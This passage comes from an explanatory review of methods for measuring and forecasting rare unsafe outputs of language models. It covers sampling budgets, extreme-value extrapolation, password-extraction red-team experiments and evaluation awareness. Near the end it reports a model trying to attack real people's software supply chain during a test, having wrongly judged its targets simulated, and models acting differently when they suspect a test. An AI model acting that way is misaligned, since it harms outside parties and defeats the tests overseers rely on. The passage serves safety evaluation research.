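*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each prompt about 100 times to see the whole range of outcomes on data science tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gets estimates from only five trials per task that stay close to a reference based on 80. It does this by fitting a statistical model to all the tasks together, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the other tasks. This result doesn't mean that five trials are enough to judge one task alone.

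Larsen's numbers measure how often a few answers give the same verdict as the majority of a larger set. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. For safety, the majority verdict may be the wrong thing to estimate. If a model complies with a dangerous request 20% of the time, its majority verdict is refusal, so even a perfect estimate of that verdict would hide the problem.

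Finding rare failures on one prompt takes far more repeats. If the prompt has a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour each time, testers need 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The best number of runs per problem also depends on how much a new problem costs relative to another run. Zhou and colleagues calculate that for their programming problems, five runs each would be the best use of a budget if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run, while one run each would be best if new problems were nearly free. Even then, it is worth repeating some problems a few times, because testers can't measure the correlation without repeats.

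A tester who can collect 3,000 answers should divide them according to the claim. For an average failure rate, the best plan is to draw 3,000 different requests from the relevant population, put each in a random wording and template, and collect one answer to each at the temperature users will get. If every answer were safe, the upper bound on that rate would be 0.1%. For a claim about one especially dangerous request, the tester could instead try 100 random wordings and collect 30 answers to each. If all were safe, the average failure rate would be at most about 3% over all such wordings and at most 0.1% over the 100 tested. The tester could infer little from either design about an attacker who is looking for the worst wording.

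### Guidance from government institutes

Official guidance supports much of this but lets testers choose most of the numbers. NAAIMES, whose network includes institutes from the US, the UK, the EU and Japan, tells evaluators to run several trials per item and to balance the number of trials against the budget. It recommends calculating in advance how many items a test needs and reporting results with error bars. It also distinguishes between average scores, which describe typical performance, and worst-case statistics, which help assess risk.

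NAAIMES's discussion of wording is mainly about adjusting prompts to bring out what a model can do. That suits capability tests, where a poor prompt can hide an ability. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves across the wordings users choose needs a sample of those wordings instead of the best one.

NIST's statistical model separates variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. The language models NIST tested averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but on one task their answers to each question were more consistent and their scores varied more between questions. Asking each question repeatedly would be more useful on the other task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a separate draft on running benchmark tests, which was open for public comment until March 31, 2026.

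The NAAIMES guidance explicitly excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and attempts to break its safeguards, including automated refusal tests. Most of the safety claims discussed here rely on such tests. In a preliminary review of nine public developer documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None gave the correlation between trials, which readers would need to calculate an effective sample size.

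## Forecasting rare failures at the scale of deployment

If a model passes a test of 3,000 prompts without failing, its true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. To estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a test, researchers have to extrapolate from the prompts that came closest to failing.

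### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose a model answers n queries once each, and pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them shows the behaviour is

aggregate risk = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the queries. With a million queries at one in a million each, this is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but by luck there may be none or several.

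The same average risk can also sit in a few prompts:

| Elicitation probabilities in a million queries | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of a failure if someone resends the riskiest prompt 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million for every query | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10% for ten queries, zero for the rest | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 100% for one query, zero for the rest | 100% | 100% |

(These figures are for a fixed set of queries. If the million queries are random draws from a much larger population with this average risk, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for every pattern, because the draw could include several of the risky prompts or none.)

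How the risk is spread across prompts affects an attacker's prospects more than it affects the aggregate risk. If the risk is the same for every prompt, resending one is nearly pointless, but if a few prompts account for all of it, anyone who finds one can trigger the behaviour repeatedly.

How risk is distributed across prompts also matters to a forecaster. If every prompt has the same small risk, measuring one prompt's elicitation probability precisely is enough. If one prompt in a million carries all the risk, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly measure zero for every prompt. Forecasting is possible between these extremes, where risk rises gradually from typical prompts to the worst ones.

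### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, forecast the highest elicitation probability that a large deployment will contain. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 prompts from the population that the model will face.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability p.
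3. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), with natural logarithms.
4. Take the ten highest scores and use their ranks to estimate how rare each one is. About one prompt in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
5. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
6. For a deployment of n queries, extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

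For example, suppose the ten highest scores run from −2.0 to −1.5 and lie on a line:

| Share of prompts that reach the score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

No prompt in the test had more than about a 1% chance of eliciting the behaviour, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is a 19% chance.

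The reason to expect a straight line is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest look like. In one, the Gumbel pattern, log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume this pattern and test whether the forecasts come true.

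To forecast the aggregate risk, they sample elicitation probabilities, taking ordinary values from the test and extreme ones from the line, and put them into the product formula.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all designed to extract instructions. They tested two Claude models and the base models behind them. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

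One method used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Its forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000.

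Errors this large are possible because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

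Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk from 1,000 prompts with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. They also found that this risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

The deployments they simulated were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries means extrapolating a thousand times further. They expect the method to work at that scale, but checking it would require millions or billions of queries.

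### A regular tail from irregular prompts

The forecast uses only a sorted list of elicitation probabilities. If we shuffled those probabilities among the prompts, so that similar wordings had unrelated probabilities, the sorted list and the forecast would stay the same. The tail of the distribution can therefore be regular even if behaviour varies irregularly from one prompt to the next, much as the logistic map spends a predictable share of its time below 0.1.

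Angell and colleagues found both features in the same data. They needed to estimate very small elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure directly, so they drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version gives some harmful answer 10,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. These estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

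Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Yet they could use a random 30% of all 7,725 rewordings to reliably forecast the worst cases in the other 70%.

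That test is easier than forecasting for new requests, because each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so practically every request had some wordings in both parts. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict the worst of the other wordings of the same requests, but a deployed model will also receive requests that nobody tested.

Measuring tiny probabilities also requires a judge that very rarely flags safe answers by mistake. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. But a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests. The judge seems to have been better than that, at least on some models, because it flagged any of Olmo-3-7B's answers on only 17.9% of requests.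 If its false alarms were spread evenly across that model's answers, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000.

### What makes a forecast too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where this method's errors come from. Some of the error comes from luck in the ten highest scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average somewhat rarer, so the fitted line climbs too fast. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

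The forecast can also be wrong because the tail isn't straight. If scores rise faster than the line among rare prompts, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

An unseen cluster of dangerous prompts is a more serious problem. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always works, and the other prompts have low scores. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no examples of the trick, in which case the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts. A million queries would include about ten examples. A better fitting method wouldn't help if the ordinary prompts carry no information about the trick.

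Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case. They told a small model to keep a password secret, then tested the model with moderately hard attempts to extract the password, plus a few prompts that an automated search had optimised against the model. The optimised prompts made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts would contain at least one about 94% of the time.

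They also checked the method on real prompts, where its forecasts were less accurate than Jones and colleagues' figures would suggest. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and had been marked as toxic. They measured risk as the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment only eight times as large.

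A likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues used one model to generate all the prompts about a substance, while many people with different aims wrote the WildChat prompts. A more varied set of prompts is more likely to contain rare clusters. But the first word of a reply is a crude measure of harm, so this result may not apply to serious misuse.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its worst failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. But the training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When they trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

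### How many answers before an unsafe one

Another approach is to predict how many times a particular prompt must be sent to get an unsafe answer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) calls this number the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, T is 1,000 on average. But there is a 10% chance that an unsafe answer comes within the first 105 answers, so a 90% lower bound on T is 106.

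The failure rate of a new prompt is unknown, so Davidov and colleagues train a second model to predict T, the number of answers sampled up to the first unsafe one, from the prompt's text. They calibrate its predictions on separate prompts, sampling answers to each until one is unsafe or they reach a limit set in advance. Some limits are too low to check the predicted lower bound on T, so they give more weight to similar prompts with higher limits. They then choose the highest bounds for which they estimate that at most 10% of prompts will produce an unsafe answer before reaching their bound.

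The resulting guarantee holds for any language model and any population of prompts, even if the second model predicts badly or successive answers depend on one another. But it requires new prompts to come from the same population as the calibration prompts, and "unsafe" means whatever the judging software labels unsafe.

The 90% target is a share of all prompts and doesn't apply to each prompt separately. Suppose 5% of prompts are about weapons, and the bound is far too high for all of them. If the bound is right for every other prompt, it still covers 95% of prompts and meets the target, but a user who saw "at least 106 safe answers" beside a weapons prompt would be badly misled.

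The guarantee also allows for luck in the calibration. For a 90% target at 95% confidence, the theorem as Davidov and colleagues state it guarantees at best about 75% coverage with 1,000 calibration prompts and about 85% with 10,000. Actual coverage may be closer to the target, since theorems of this kind allow for unfavourable cases.

Irregular behaviour can make the bounds useless, even though the guarantee still holds. If 20% of prompts fail on the first answer and the second model can't predict which ones, the only bound that holds for 90% of prompts is one answer, and that bound holds for every prompt by definition.

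### When real use differs from the test

All these methods assume that test prompts and real queries come from the same population. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be as similar as we like by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. For example, if one query in ten million is dangerous in a new way, the population has hardly changed, but a billion queries will include about 100 such queries.

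The choice of population also affects methods that look for rare failures directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, and looks for variations of them with results at least as severe. If it keeps the worst tenth in each of three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 1,000 of the original population. It can reach rare events with as few as 200 evaluations.

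Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, this search benefits from smooth behaviour. If variations on a severe prompt were no more likely to be severe than any other prompt, the search would be no faster than random sampling.

Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from the embeddings of a separate model. Replacing that model changed the population of prompts, which substantially changed the estimated probabilities. They warn that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

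### Models that recognise tests

Cues that reveal a test can make the measured failure rate far lower than the rate in deployment. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of the prompts it classifies as tests and on 2% of all others. If it classifies 96% of test prompts as tests, its measured failure rate is 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 2%, or about 0.18%. If it classifies only 5% of deployment prompts as tests, its failure rate there is about 1.9%, more than ten times higher. A larger test with the same cues would make the 0.18% estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

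The 2% and the 5% are invented, but the 96% comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because the model might raise the same suspicion just as often in real conversations. It also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

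Some evidence suggests that models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit by Anthropic that used the models' internal states as well as their text. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the auditors linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect is or whether it makes the model look safer or less safe.

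The direction isn't obvious, because a model that believes it is in a test may take more risks. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They found similar results with models from other companies, and recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

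To measure the effect of a cue, testers have to vary it, for example by running the same tasks with and without the features that give the test away. Comparing runs where the model's output mentions a possible test with runs where it doesn't is less reliable, because the tasks in the two groups may differ and a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make both the prompts and the setting more realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most safety tests are unrepresentative and recognisable as tests. They take conversations that people had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each one, and have the new model write the next reply. They then use the share of replies that show an undesired behaviour to forecast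 how often it will occur after release.

OpenAI later released the models, so it could compare the forecasts with real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that in the GPT-5.4 study, among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predicting the direction is much easier than estimating the rate, but few other forecasts have been compared with an actual deployment.

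Eshra and colleagues note that this method loses precision when a behaviour is very rare, because it counts failures instead of extrapolating to them. Old conversations also can't contain attacks that people invent after the new model's release.
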